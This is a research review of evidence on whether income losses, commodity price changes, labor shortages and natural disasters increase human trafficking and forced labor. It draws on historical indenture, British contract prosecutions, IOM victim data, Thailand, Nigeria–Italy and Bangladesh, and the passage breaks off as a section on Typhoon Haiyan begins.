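Losing an income gives people a stronger reason to migrate but leaves them with less money for the journey. If a trip costs $400, a family whose savings fall from $1,000 to $600 in a drought can still pay for someone to leave, but a family whose savings fall from $500 to $200 no longer can. The same shock can therefore increase migration among people who were getting by and reduce it among the poorest. Distant employers can't reach those who stay, but a local moneylender or kiln owner can still exploit them.

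Recruiters who advance the fare make it possible for even the poorest people to migrate, but they then have to recover the money from someone who has no collateral and will soon be in another country. Mahmoud and Trebesch, in *The Economics of Human Trafficking and Labour Migration*, describe a model by Friebel and Guriev in which intermediaries lend migrants the cost of the journey and can enforce repayment only while the migrants work illegally. A migrant who found a legal job could stop paying, so the lender has a reason to prevent it. They also describe a model by Tamura in which a smuggler decides whether exploiting the migrants would be profitable after they have set off. Migrants in that model may choose freely to leave and still become victims of trafficking.

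Mahmoud and Trebesch also tested who is most at risk, using a 2006 survey of 5,513 randomly chosen households in Belarus, Bulgaria, Moldova, Romania and Ukraine. Interviewers asked whether a close family member had taken a job abroad and then been locked up and made to work for little or no pay, or had lost their passport and been made to work in the sex trade. Of the 1,563 families with a migrant, 108 (about 7%) reported a victim. Only 22 of those cases involved the sex trade. The survey sampled ordinary households, so the results do not depend on which victims the police or aid organizations had found. However, it missed people who had never returned or been in touch.

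The share of households with a migrant was the strongest predictor of trafficking in a region. Raising that share from 20% to 37% more than doubled the probability that a household would report a victim. Each migrant family faced a higher risk in regions with more migration, especially where many migrants worked illegally, so the increase was not only due to more people leaving. This is probably because recruiters can operate more cheaply where many people want to leave and where smugglers and job agents already do business.

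Household poverty did not predict trafficking. This is weaker evidence against a role for income than it seems, because the survey measured poverty after the migrants had left, when they might have been sending money home, and had no poverty data for Bulgaria and Romania. Regional measures such as infant mortality did not predict more trafficking either.

Job loss could still matter by causing people to migrate. Households in which someone had a job at home were much less likely to have a member abroad, and 88% of respondents said that people migrated because they lacked income or work. If a factory closure led 100 more families to send someone abroad, and they faced the same risk as the migrant families in the survey, about seven would eventually report a victim. The number could be higher if people who have just lost a job take worse offers, or lower if they leave from places where few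 recruiters operate. The survey cannot show which, because it did not record when anyone lost a job.

For *Factors of Vulnerability to Human Trafficking and Prospects for Reintegration*, Artadi, Bjorkman and La Ferrara (2010) interviewed girls and young women aged 14 and over in 12 shelters around the city of Cebu in the Philippines, and asked about the period before each of them left home. About a third were victims of trafficking for sexual exploitation, according to Kuechen, in *Poverty, information, and human trafficking in the Philippines*. The others, who were also vulnerable, served as the comparison group.

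*Understanding Child Sex Trafficking by Use of Victim-Level Data* (Bjorkman Nyqvist, Kuecken and colleagues, 2025) found that a negative rainfall shock in the year before a girl left home predicted trafficking, as did having more older sisters. Families do not cause the weather, so a violent or neglectful home cannot explain the rainfall result. But the study compares trafficked girls with other girls in shelters, and bad weather may have driven some of the other girls from home as well. If so, the comparison understates the effect of the shock. The study also covers only victims who reached a shelter.

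Friends were the most common route into trafficking, and only 27% of the girls had found their job through a professional recruiter. Mahmoud and Trebesch cite a similar finding from southeastern Europe, where acquaintances had recruited 60% of victims, mostly by promising to find them work abroad. Family members who have already migrated may offer better protection. In a separate survey of 1,679 Moldovan migrants, those with more relatives who had migrated before them were less likely to be victims, although the survey identified only 31 cases.

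Artadi and colleagues found that the trafficked girls in the Philippines had underestimated their chances of becoming pregnant, falling ill or using drugs after they left, and overestimated their chances of marrying a foreigner or sending money home. The girls described these expectations afterward, so their experiences may have affected how they remembered them. Still, deception works best on people who have no reliable way to check an offer, and a family that needs money within weeks has less time to find a way to check.

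### Indian indenture

From 1834 to 1917, recruiters in India signed up more than 1.3 million people to work in British colonies, mostly on sugar plantations that had previously used enslaved Africans. Contracts usually ran for three to five years, according to *The Agreement and the Girmitiya* (2021), a legal history of the system. Workers received a fixed wage, housing and the promise of a passage home, but could not change employers, according to *The Political Economy of Indian Indentured Labor in the Nineteenth Century*. Researchers can use the colonies' detailed records to check what was happening in the places people left.

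Persaud (2017), in *Why sell oneself into (temporary) slavery?*, assembled about 250,000 records of individual indentured Indian workers and traced the workers to their home districts. The data, published as *Indian indentureship* (Persaud 2019), cover migrants to Fiji, Natal, Suriname and Jamaica between 1873 and 1916, though the Jamaican records begin only around 1905. Persaud compared migration with local wages, prices and economic volatility at the time of departure.

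Districts with more volatile economies were more likely to send workers and sent more of them. Persaud argues that the contract worked as insurance. A farmer who could not predict next year's harvest or the price of grain might give up the freedom to change jobs in return for a fixed wage. People from the more volatile districts were also less likely to return to India.

The insurance was worth less than it appeared because plantations often paid less than the official wage, and many cut pay to punish workers or when the sugar price fell. Recruits could not know this in advance, so they may still have valued the promise.

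It is also unclear how far Persaud's result applies to sudden losses. Volatility is a risk that people live with and can plan for, whereas a layoff or a failed harvest has already happened. Castes that owned and invested in land responded more strongly to volatility than castes that lived at subsistence, so volatility does not seem to have mainly driven out the most desperate. Volatile districts may also have differed in other ways, such as how many recruiters worked there.

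A famine is somewhat like a sudden loss of income. The Environment & Society Portal's *Reaction of the Indian population* attributes the departure of hundreds of thousands of indentured workers to starvation in India. That is plausible, but the number who left in famine years does not show how many would have left without a famine.

Better evidence comes from indenture within India, on the tea plantations of Assam. Gupta and Swamy (2013), in *Unfree Labour*, studied migration to seven tea districts between 1883 and 1900. Many workers came from poor areas several hundred miles away and could not pay for the journey, so planters paid for it and tied them to the plantation until they had earned the money back. Planters feared that neighboring planters would lure workers away before then. Even in 1929, after transport had improved, recruiting a worker cost about 150 rupees, or 11 months of a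 man's wages.

Two laws helped planters stop workers from leaving. Under the Workman's Breach of Contract Act, a worker who left within three years risked arrest by the authorities. The courts usually sent these workers back to the plantation instead of to prison. Of 77 workers convicted in 1884, 10 went to jail. Under the harsher Special Act, contracts could last five years and planters could arrest runaways themselves. Suspected runaways could also be detained at railway stations and river landings.

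Gupta and Swamy examined what brought people to Assam under the Special Act. The number of migrants who came through *sardars*, plantation workers who recruited in their own communities, rose when conditions in the migrants' home areas were bad. It did not respond to the price of tea, even though planters wanted more labor when the price rose. The number who came through commercial contractors rose strongly with the tea price.

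This is probably because people who heard about Assam from their neighbors knew how harsh it was and accepted its coercive contracts only when hardship at home left them little choice. Contractors could probably find people who knew less, and bring in more of them when demand for labor rose and planters were willing to pay. Nobody surveyed the migrants, so the study infers what they knew from how they responded to prices.

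### Was signing a choice?

British abolitionists called indenture a disguised return to slavery, while planters and officials defended it as free labor under contract. The workers' own views are hard to recover. According to *The Agreement and the Girmitiya*, official inquiries dismissed indentured Indians as unreliable witnesses, except when they answered questions about their conditions in front of their overseers.

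*Between unfreedoms* (Hui and Kambhampati, 2021) reports that only about a third of the workers went back to India, although they had a subsidized passage. The low rate of return shows little about whether they had signed freely, though some people take it as a sign that they were content. Many contracts offered the return journey only after a decade of plantation labor, and by then a worker might have had children in the colony and nothing to return to in India.

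The modern definition of forced labor dates from after indenture ended, but it helps to separate the cases. A man whom a contractor misled about the wage or the work had not given informed consent. A man who knew what Assam was like and went because his family was starving had consented under that definition, since hunger alone does not count as coercion. Many people would hesitate to call his decision free, but if every job taken out of hunger counted as forced labor, the term would cover much of the world's badly paid work and would no longer distinguish employers who offer bad jobs from those who stop workers from leaving.

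The difference between the two men mattered less once they arrived. If either wanted to leave before his contract ended but stayed because the planter could have him arrested, he was working under threat of a penalty. In Mauritius, early regulations punished unemployment with forced labor or imprisonment and renewed contracts automatically, so even a worker who had served the full term could not freely stop. A loss of income can therefore lead to forced labor even if nobody forces the person to sign, because hardship can lead them to accept a contract that their employer can punish them for leaving.

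Planters argued that without the power to hold workers, nobody would have advanced the fare, and people fleeing a famine would have had nowhere to go. The tea industry gives some reason to doubt this. Planters in Assam's Surma Valley came to rely mainly on the milder law, and those in Darjeeling and the Dooars used no indenture. Planters also hired more workers outside the Special Act when the tea price rose, which Gupta and Swamy interpret as a sign that losing workers to rivals was a fairly small problem in at least parts of Assam.

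The comparison is somewhat unfair to the planters who used the Special Act most, because they paid more to recruit each worker and so had more to lose if the worker left. In 1896, it cost 115 rupees to recruit a worker from Chota Nagpur, the main source of labor for the remote Brahmaputra Valley, but only 60 rupees to recruit one from the northwestern areas that supplied many of the Surma Valley's workers. Employers could manage without the harshest penalties where the journey was cheap, but a worker who had just lost everything could not pay for an expensive one, so someone else had to.

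## Commodity price falls, booms and labor shortages

When the world price of coffee or copper collapses, incomes fall in the countries that export it. The main study of whether commodity price changes affect trafficking found that fewer of a country's citizens were identified as trafficking victims in the year after its export prices rose.

Research on employers suggests that coercion can also rise when labor is scarce. In nineteenth-century Britain, employers prosecuted more workers during labor shortages, and migrants in Thailand have reported more abuse during shortages. This evidence and the findings on price falls can both be right, because price falls affect how badly people need work, while the pressure in a shortage is on employers who need workers.

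### Export prices and detected victims

The World Bank and IOM's *Economic Shocks and Human Trafficking Risks* (2022) uses the files of nearly 50,000 trafficking victims from more than 130 countries, whom the IOM and its partners assisted between 2002 and 2018. Where the files give the type of exploitation, 58% of victims reported forced labor and 35% sexual exploitation. The study analyzes all types of exploitation together.

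The IOM recorded almost every victim's citizenship, but the country of exploitation for only about 70% of them. The researchers therefore counted how many citizens of each country the IOM registered as victims each year, wherever they had been exploited. They then used country and year fixed effects to test whether that number changed after an economic shock.

Their main measure of a shock is the change in world prices for the commodities that a country exports, weighted by the size of those exports relative to GDP, as in a shift-share design. The measure leaves out any commodity for which the country is big enough to move the world price. The weights come from export patterns in 1978–82, so recent decisions about what to export cannot affect them, but they fit badly wherever an economy has changed since. The researchers allowed a year for price changes to take effect.

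The second measure marks a year as a "GDP shock" if the country's fall in income per person was among the worst 15% in the sample. In the summary statistics, a quarter of country-years are marked as shocks, which is more than expected from a 15% cutoff. GDP shocks are also harder to interpret than price changes, because a political crisis can shrink the economy and help traffickers at the same time.

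| Shock | Coefficient (standard error) | Change in detected victims | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export prices rise by one standard deviation | −0.124 (0.055) | 12% fewer the next year | 2% to 21% fewer |
| GDP shock | 0.076 (0.084) | 8% more | 8% fewer to 27% more |

The price result is statistically significant, but the data are consistent with anything from a negligible effect to a large one. The GDP result is not statistically significant. Random-effects models, which also use differences between countries, give similar coefficients of −0.109 for prices and 0.087 for GDP shocks.

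The price effect is small in absolute terms for most countries. The typical country-year had about eight registered victims (the geometric mean), so a 12% change is about one person. Because the study uses logarithms, a rise from 8 to 9 victims in one country counts as much as a rise from 800 to 900 in another.

A policy brief on the study, the World Bank's *Economic Shocks and Human Trafficking Risks* (2022), restates the finding in terms of price falls, with a typical fall associated with about 12% more detected victims. This follows only if falls have an equal and opposite effect to rises. The study assumes this in its regression and does not estimate the effect of falls separately.

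A price fall also differs from job loss because it lowers farmers' earnings and government revenue as well as employment. The regressions include the unemployment rate, and higher unemployment was associated with slightly fewer detected victims, though the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero (−0.153, with a standard error of 0.259). This does not show that unemployment is harmless, because official unemployment rates are a poor measure of hardship in countries where few people can afford to be without work. And if price falls increase trafficking partly by putting people out of work, the estimated effect of prices will miss that part, because the regressions hold unemployment constant.

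### Weaknesses of the price result

The World Bank and IOM acknowledge that they could not correct for victims the IOM never meets. They assume instead that detected cases rise when trafficking does.

They reasonably argue that price changes, unlike GDP shocks, do not distort the count much. Anti-trafficking organizations might expand in a country whose economy is collapsing, but a drop in the world price of cotton is unlikely to have that effect. Also, where the files give the country of exploitation, about 80% of victims were exploited abroad. The number of these victims who are found probably depends more on the police and charities there than on the budget at home.

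But the study doesn't rule out another explanation. When export revenue rises, a government may be able to run its own shelters, so fewer victims need the IOM. Registered cases would then fall after good years and rise after bad ones, even if the amount of trafficking never changed.

More than half of the possible country-years are also missing. The data cover 130 countries over 17 years, which would give 2,210 country-years, but the analysis starts from 1,062. The lowest number of victims in any of them is one, so years with no registered victims seem to be excluded. If a price fall took a country from zero victims to ten, the regression would not include that change. Countries with only a few years of data also make the fixed-effects estimates less precise.

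The timing is uncertain too. The study appears to count victims in the year when the IOM registered them, and many files lack a timeline of how the person came to be exploited. Suppose a recruiter traps a man in forced labor in 2007, prices fall in 2008 and the IOM registers him in 2009. He would count as a case that followed the price fall, although his exploitation began before it.

Even if the national pattern is real, it does not show who became a victim. When the copper price falls, the victims might be miners who lost their jobs, or the daughters of farmers who used to sell food to miners. They might also be people with no connection to copper who were hurt by government spending cuts.

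The researchers also tested Walk Free's figures, which cover one year and 60 of the countries in this check. The price coefficient was larger, at −0.315, but not statistically significant (standard error 0.219). Walk Free calculated its figures partly from risk factors such as weak governance and a lack of basic needs, so this check to some extent compares economic conditions with an estimate already based on economic conditions. The researchers report consistent results from a third dataset, covering 74 countries, but did not publish them.

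No journal version or independent replication of the study seems to have appeared since 2022. Outsiders would find it hard to replicate because the IOM keeps the files confidential to protect victims. The price result is one moderately significant estimate from an unusually rich but selective dataset. It deserves some weight, mainly because exporters do not control world prices.

### Courts, anti-trafficking policy and social protection

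The World Bank and IOM also examined whether GDP shocks do less damage in countries with better institutions. They measured institutions using indexes of the rule of law and access to justice, which run from 0 to 1, and social protection spending as a share of GDP. Each regression includes an interaction term that measures how much the effect of a shock changes as the measure rises. The last three columns of the table below apply the published coefficients to countries at different points in the sample.

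| Institution | Interaction (standard error) | Effect of a GDP shock, weak institution | Average institution | Strong institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of law | −1.811 (0.673) | 154% more victims | 53% more | 8% fewer |
| Access to justice | −1.569 (0.872) | 115% more | 47% more | 1% more |
| Social protection spending | −0.256 (0.106) | 132% more | 48% more | 5% fewer |

"Weak" and "strong" here mean one standard deviation below and above the average. For social protection spending, those levels are about 1.3% and 4.8% of GDP. The access-to-justice interaction is significant only at the 10% level.

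The researchers also compared countries by the US State Department's annual ratings of governments' efforts against trafficking. A GDP shock was associated with 46% fewer detected victims in countries with the top rating, Tier 1, but about 48% more in Tier 2 and about twice as many in the two lowest groups. However, the ratings depend partly on how many cases a country reports, so they are not independent of the number of detected victims.

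There is good reason to doubt these estimates, which imply that courts and welfare spending make a very large difference. With average institutions, a GDP shock appears to raise detected cases by around 50%, but in the main analysis the average effect was 8% and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The likely explanation is that the published institution regressions have year effects but no country effects, so they compare different countries with one another. Suppose two countries have weak courts, but one also has frequent recessions, a long history of emigration and a busy IOM office, while the other has none of these. The regression would attribute the difference in victims to the recessions.

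The researchers write that their main results hold when they add country effects, and that price shocks produce a similar pattern, but the published tables show neither result. Countries that spend more on social protection also tend to be richer and better policed, so the spending itself may not be what protects people. Trials that give support to some households and not others are much better suited to testing whether it does.

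### Master and Servant prosecutions

Until 1875, a British worker who quit before the end of a contract could go to prison. The Master and Servant Acts covered most manual workers, from miners to shoemakers. Under the 1823 Act, magistrates could sentence those who quit to up to three months of hard labor. An 1867 reform replaced immediate imprisonment with fines, but courts could still order people back to work and jail those who refused or could not pay.

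*Coercive Contract Enforcement* (Naidu and Yuchtman, 2011) studies these prosecutions in 219 districts of England and Wales from 1858 to 1875. Employers brought more than 10,000 cases a year, which exceeded prosecutions for petty theft. In the median district in an 1874 parliamentary report, over two-thirds of cases concerned workers who had left their employer. A case cost at most 40 shillings in fees, and employers won at least 70% of the time in every source the paper cites. Workers often agreed to go back after the magistrate threatened them with prison.

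Nationally, prosecutions rose when unemployment fell. That pattern could have many causes, so Naidu and Yuchtman used changes in the prices of textiles, iron and coal, much as the World Bank and IOM later used export prices. A higher iron price should raise labor demand most in districts that make iron. Prosecutions rose after favorable price changes in all three industries.

In 1866 a witness told a parliamentary committee that prosecutions in the pottery trade had increased because of "the present prosperous state of trade". Manufacturers were holding workers to annual contracts and taking every small breach to court. The witness described one man who wanted to change employers when labor was scarce and others were offering better terms, but his yearly contract prevented him from leaving.

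However, the number of prosecutions is a misleading guide to how many people were working under threat of punishment. Suppose a potter has a one-year contract at 25 shillings a week. In a boom, rival firms offer 30, so he tries to leave and his employer takes him to court. In a slump, rivals offer 20, so he stays and nobody prosecutes him. He would face the same punishment for leaving in either year, but he appears in court records only in the boom. Booms led employers to use the law more, but did not necessarily subject more people to it.

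It is also debatable whether these workers were in forced labor, since some of them wanted long contracts. In 1844, when mine owners replaced an annual contract with a monthly one, miners asked for six months. Miners in Durham asked for annual contracts again during the boom of 1854. Naidu and Yuchtman argue that the threat of prosecution let workers trade higher wages for steadier ones, because employers would keep people on through a slump only if they could hold them in a boom. Persaud makes a similar argument about Indian indenture.

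After Parliament abolished criminal penalties in 1875, wages in counties that had seen more prosecutions rose faster and followed changes in demand more closely. This fits the insurance argument, since workers gave up some security and got higher pay. But as with indenture, someone who agreed to the contract and later stayed only to avoid prison was not working voluntarily, so many of these cases would probably meet the modern definition of forced labor.

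The link between booms and prosecutions is less secure than it first appeared. In *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"*, Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues (2024) reproduced all the regression tables in Naidu and Yuchtman's published paper (2013), then reran the analysis in other reasonable ways. The results held in 50% of the checks, and the test statistics averaged 74% of their original size.

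That is about normal for the field. The wider project examined 17 papers from the *American Economic Review*, and on average 51% of the checks gave significant results, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The robustness reproducibility of the American Economic Review* (2025).

The two checks that cast doubt on the result are important, though. In the first, Campbell and colleagues compared Master and Servant prosecutions with prosecutions for other offenses. A cotton boom can fill a town with new arrivals and make its courts busier in general, so breach-of-contract cases may rise even if coercion has not become more attractive to employers. The second check allowed each region its own trend from year to year, so that districts were compared only with others in the same region. The result is weaker in this comparison, so something else that was happening across a region such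 as the industrial north may explain part of it.

The testimony and the wage changes after 1875 still support Naidu and Yuchtman's account. Employers probably would not have gone to court so often over workers who left if they had not needed those workers.

### Labor shortages in Thailand

Thailand is a modern test case because its employers depend heavily on migrants, who are given only temporary, restricted legal status. More than 5.3 million foreign nationals lived there in early 2024, most of them from Myanmar, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *Thailand Accepts Its Status as a Migrant Hub*.

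de Zegher, Rende Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Skilled Labor Shortages Contribute to Forced Labor*, combined two sets of records from 2018 to 2020. The first, from the Myanmar government and the Issara Institute, a nonprofit organization, showed how many Burmese workers Thai companies were seeking each week. The second came from Issara's hotline, which migrants can call or message about problems at work.

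Simply comparing shortages with complaints would be misleading, because abuse can also cause shortages. If a factory manager withholds wages, people quit and the factory needs replacements. De Zegher and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects shortages and affects abuse only through them. Their estimate uses only the part of the shortage that the instrument predicts. It will be wrong if the instrument also affects abuse in another way, for instance by changing how much overtime customers' orders require.

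They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the shortage of low-skilled workers raised reported abuse by at least 34.5% over the following two to four weeks. Shortages that large occurred about 10% of the time. Provinces with more strained labor markets on average also tended to have more unexpected shortages.

The timing suggests that employers were putting more pressure on their existing staff. Replacements could not arrive quickly. A source interviewed by the Pulitzer Center said the wait under the official recruitment agreement between Thailand and Myanmar was three months. A manager with an order to fill and too few workers might demand longer hours, refuse leave or keep passports to stop more workers from leaving. Liu (2022), a co-author who reported the same estimate in an MIT thesis, blames the inability to fill vacancies efficiently. Liu also worked with Issara on a system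 for matching migrants with employers.

A shortage could also lead workers to report more of the abuse that was already happening. In the survey of migrants in Thailand, fear of retaliation was one of the main reasons for not reporting abuse. A worker whom the factory cannot replace has less to fear from calling a hotline. In the study's data, increased reporting is hard to distinguish from a real increase in abuse, and the two probably occur together.

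Reported abuse also covers much more than forced labor, despite the paper's title. Issara Institute's *Top 5 Labour abuses in 2019 2020* (2021) explains that Issara sorts what it hears into 77 types and four levels of severity. The lowest level consists of questions and routine communication, and the second includes complaints about practices that break no national law. Complaints might therefore rise by a third because of many more disputes over pay or hours, with few new cases of forced labor.

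Given those limits, the Thai evidence is more consistent with the British evidence than with the idea that workers can protect themselves when labor is scarce. As in Bohemia, when workers cannot easily leave, a labor shortage mainly gives employers a stronger reason to hold on to them.

### When a slump and a shortage coincide

The number of people in forced labor depends on how many take risky jobs and what share of them employers then coerce. In a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 people a year take such jobs and employers coerce 10% of them, which makes 100 victims. If hardship at home raises the number who take the jobs to 1,300, there are 130 victims. If a labor shortage instead raises the share coerced to 13%, there are also 130. If both happen, the effects multiply and there are 169 victims, more than the 160 that adding the two increases would give.

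| Where workers come from | Where they work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes fall | Demand for labor holds up | More detected victims (World Bank and IOM) |
| No unusual hardship | Labor is scarce | More prosecutions (Naidu and Yuchtman) and more reported abuse (de Zegher and colleagues) |
| Incomes fall | Labor is scarce | Probably the greatest risk, but no study has measured it directly |
| Incomes fall | Demand for labor falls too | Unclear; recorded cases fell in the pandemic, partly because aid groups reached fewer people |

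The World Bank and IOM study probably belongs in the first row. Its year effects remove worldwide slumps, so the remaining variation comes mostly from prices falling in one country while other economies continue as normal. The World Bank and IOM similarly argue in their theory that a crisis in one country need not reduce the demand for workers in another, and that it makes recruiting people from the first country more profitable because they will accept less.

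They expect two opposing effects on people who look for work near home. Employers gain bargaining power and can exploit workers more easily, but wages may fall so low that employers have no need for threats. They count both outcomes as trafficking, which is too broad, because a desperate person in a bad job is not necessarily a trafficking victim. The theory's prediction is therefore clear for people who migrate but much less certain for those who stay.

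Hardship at home and high tea prices each brought more workers to the tea plantations of Assam, though through different recruiters. A famine in a year of high tea prices would have given planters more desperate recruits and more reason to keep them from leaving.

After a coup in 2014, Thailand's new government announced a crackdown on migrant workers. It never carried this out, but the threat led 220,000 Cambodians to leave, about a third of those working in Thailand, according to the Migration Policy Institute. Back in Cambodia, many had no job, little food and debts to repay, and lenders worried about areas that relied on money from abroad. In Thailand, construction projects fell behind and companies cut production for lack of workers. The two governments soon announced plans to make it cheap and quick for people to return legally.

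Anyone offering those workers a job in Thailand would have found both eager recruits and eager employers. The episode shows that one political decision can produce both within weeks. Nobody measured whether forced labor rose, and the faster registration may have kept some people away from brokers.

It arose again after Myanmar's 2021 coup, which pushed tens of thousands of people across the border while Thailand was still short of workers. The official agreement was meant to place 150,000 Burmese workers, but many people could not wait three months or did not want to deal with the government they were fleeing. The Pulitzer Center reported that a journey through the main border crossing with a broker cost about 8,000 to 10,000 baht. Some brokers brought people to the border, and others offered them jobs in places such as garment factories. A recruiter can most easily turn the cost of a journey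 into a debt under these conditions, though again the reporting does not show how often that happened.

A boom can also produce both forces in a single country. When the price of gold rises, Peru earns more from its exports, which is a favorable change in the World Bank and IOM's measure. But operators of informal mines in the Amazon region of Madre de Dios then want more workers, and they can recruit from poor communities that the export earnings never reach. The World Bank and IOM list informal mining among the sectors with a high risk of exploitation, and cite research on the trafficking of men into the Madre de Dios gold camps. They find that the number of victims falls when export prices rise, but this is an average over whole countries, so trafficking could increase in the mining camps while it falls elsewhere.

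A direct test would check whether a price fall in one country leads to more forced labor when its migrants' destinations are short of workers. That requires knowing where victims came from and where they were exploited. The IOM files lack the place of exploitation for about 15,300 people, and the researchers concluded that they had too few observations to analyze particular routes.

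## Droughts, storms and earthquakes

Like a fall in world prices, a drought or a storm is a shock that no local employer or trafficker causes. But a disaster can change much more than people's incomes, so a rise in trafficking afterward may have causes other than lost income.

During a drought, crops fail over months and families use up their savings, but their houses remain standing and the police keep working. A typhoon or an earthquake can destroy a family's home, tools and identity documents in a few hours, separate children from their parents and leave the police unable to patrol. Aid workers also arrive after these sudden disasters, and they may prevent trafficking or uncover more of it.

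The two can also combine. For *The Vulnerability Gap*, Nimkar and Schweers (2025) interviewed a woman in the Philippines whose family had lost much of its savings as its land produced less. After a typhoon destroyed their house, she went abroad to earn money and ended up in exploitative work. She said she would have stayed at home if the family had had enough savings.

### A drought in Nigeria and trafficking in Italy

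*Drought, Mafia and Slavery*, a January 2025 draft with no named author, examines whether a drought in Edo State, in southern Nigeria, led to more trafficking crimes in Italy. Nigerian gangs recruit young women in Edo, mainly around the capital, Benin City, and exploit them in prostitution in Italy. A woman known as a *madame* pays for the journey. During a religious ritual called *juju*, the recruit promises to repay her, under threat of death to herself and her family. The madame then usually adds rent, food and clothing to the debt.

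A drought could make this offer harder to refuse, especially for families too poor to pay for a journey themselves. *Climate Immobility Traps* (2024) tests whether a lack of money keeps Nigerian households from moving.

Using the Italian interior ministry's monthly counts for 105 provinces from 2011 to 2022, the author calculated the share of slavery and trafficking crimes by foreigners that Nigerians committed. The drought measure is an index of rainfall and evaporation over the previous 12 months. In Edo, the index first reached the "severely dry" range in April 2017 and stayed there for the rest of the year.

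If gangs take victims to places where they already have contacts, a drought in Edo should most affect provinces with many Nigerian residents. The author used difference-in-differences to compare provinces that had large Nigerian communities in 2002–2010 with provinces that had small ones. The estimated effect was largest in the first quarter of 2019, almost two years after the drought became severe.

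| Provinces compared, by size of Nigerian community | Rise in Nigerians' share of crimes, early 2019 | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Above and below the median | 13.7 percentage points | 2 to 25 |
| Top 40% and bottom 40% | 20.0 points | 8 to 32 |
| Top quarter and bottom quarter | 23.7 points | 8 to 39 |

The draft's text gives the largest effect as about 23%. This is a rise of 23.7 percentage points in Nigerians' share of the trafficking crimes committed by foreigners in a province, not a 23% increase in crimes. If their share had been 30%, it would rise to about 54%, which could happen with no increase in the total number of crimes.

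The effect is also erratic. In the comparison of the top and bottom quartiles, it is significant at the 5% level in only three of the 23 quarters after the drought began, and all three are the first quarter of a year. The author notes this seasonal pattern but does not explain it.

Trafficking crimes are rare, so many provinces probably had none in some quarters. Nigerians' share of the crimes is undefined in those quarters, but the regression includes all 5,040 combinations of province and quarter, so the author must have filled any gaps with some number, perhaps zero. If it was zero, a single case could move a province's share from 0% to 100%.

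In a second analysis, the author estimates that 1,000 more Nigerian residents in a province raise Nigerians' share of the crimes by 39 points. An increase of that size would nearly double the Nigerian population of an average province, which has a little over 1,000 Nigerian residents today. The method assumes that the drought affected trafficking only by increasing the number of legal residents, but the draft says that trafficking victims are often unregistered.

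### Boats and police

The study covers only one drought, so it effectively measures what changed after April 2017 in provinces with large Nigerian communities. Anything else that affected Nigerians in Italy around that time could have produced the same result.

Irregular crossings of the central Mediterranean peaked in 2016 and fell in 2017. *A Researcher's Visit to Italy* (Omilusi 2019) discusses the surge together with the rise of Nigerian gangs in Sicily. The drought study's equations do not control for arrivals. Their time effects remove any increase that all provinces shared, but Nigerians who arrive in Italy tend to settle where other Nigerians already live, as the draft shows, so a surge in arrivals would affect the same provinces as the drought.

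The timing does not show which explanation is right either. Nearly all the differences between provinces before April 2017 are statistically insignificant, which seems to favor the drought. But the average gap between the top and bottom quarters widened by about 10 points from 2015 to 2016. The gap was widest in the first half of 2016, mostly before the dry period that the April 2017 reading covers. These estimates are too noisy to prove that the rise began early, but they fit the growth in crossings at least as well as they fit the drought.

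Women who crossed in 2016 could easily have first appeared in police records in 2018 or 2019. Women who left Edo because of the 2017 drought would have had to travel when fewer people were getting across.

The route is also much older than the drought. The Correspondent's *Want to make sense of migration?* traces it to the 1980s, when Italian businessmen in Edo married women from Benin City. The women later brought relatives to Italy, often legally, to pick tomatoes and grapes. De Haan, Aghedo and Eaton (2024) report in *Tracing the 'continuum of violence' between Nigeria and Libya* that the journey through Libya became a major smuggling and trafficking route after conflict began there in 2011.

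Changes in policing are another possible explanation. Because the study uses Nigerians' share of crimes, a general increase in trafficking investigations should not affect the results much, but a campaign against Nigerian gangs would. Italian authorities were interested in these gangs, and the draft cites a 2020 police report on the Nigerian mafia and a 2022 parliamentary inquiry. The author checked whether regions with right-wing governments recorded more trafficking crimes after the drought and found they did not. But regional governments do not run Italy's main police forces, so this check is weak evidence on whether the police had changed their priorities.

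The author also randomly assigned the sizes of the Nigerian communities to provinces, and the effect disappeared. This supports the idea that large communities mattered, but it cannot show that the drought did. A more helpful finding is that other states in southern Nigeria had similar droughts before April 2017 without a clear rise in trafficking crimes in Italy, as one would expect if the gangs recruit mainly in Edo.

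Nigerians' share of trafficking crimes probably rose in these provinces, but the study cannot show how much of the increase the drought caused. It has no data on the victims' families, and women recruited around a city may not have depended on a harvest. A better test would use several droughts at different times, or check whether victims came from the driest parts of Edo.

### Floods and a cyclone in Bangladesh

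*Sexual Exploitation of Trafficked Children* (Shoji and Tsubota, 2021) matches individual victims to the disasters in their home districts. It uses a 2008 survey by Bangladesh's statistics bureau of 1,418 children in the sex trade, of whom 101 (12.5% after weighting) said they were victims of trafficking. Local charities and sex workers helped find the children, so the survey included victims who had not been rescued, but it probably still missed those under the tightest control.

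Shoji and Tsubota counted how many of three recent disasters (floods in 2004 and 2007 and a cyclone in 2007) had hit each child's home district. More trafficked children came from districts hit by more disasters, and a larger share of the children from those districts in the sex trade had been trafficked. The number of children who had entered the trade without being trafficked was related only to the district's population.

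If the disasters had increased trafficking only by making families poorer, more children would probably have entered without a trafficker too. The pattern suggests that recruiters took advantage of the disasters. Brokers were involved in 58% of the trafficking cases, and about half of the victims had been promised a job. Shoji and Tsubota also cite a government survey in which poor families rarely responded to a shock by sending children to work elsewhere.

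Flood-prone districts may differ from others in ways that also attract traffickers. In their main analysis, Shoji and Tsubota therefore control for whether a severe flood hit the district in 1998, since the children were too young to be in the sex trade then. This makes the result more credible, but it is still based on 101 victims and three disasters. The analysis also cannot separate the effect of lost income from that of destroyed homes or weaker policing.

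The finding agrees with the study of girls in Philippine shelters, where bad rainfall in the year before a girl left home predicted trafficking. These two studies are better evidence than the Italian crime data because they connect the shock to the places or families victims came from.

### Few cases after Typhoon Haiyan

Warnings that criminals are snatching children have followed major disasters since the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, including earthquakes in Pakistan, Haiti and Nepal. *A Phenomenon Displaced* (Weeks, 2025) investigates the basis for such warnings after Typhoon Haiyan, which killed at least 6,300 people in the Philippines in November 2013. Weeks had heard many rumors of trafficking there as an aid worker, and returned in 2017 and 2018 to interview officials, prosecutors, charity staff and academics.

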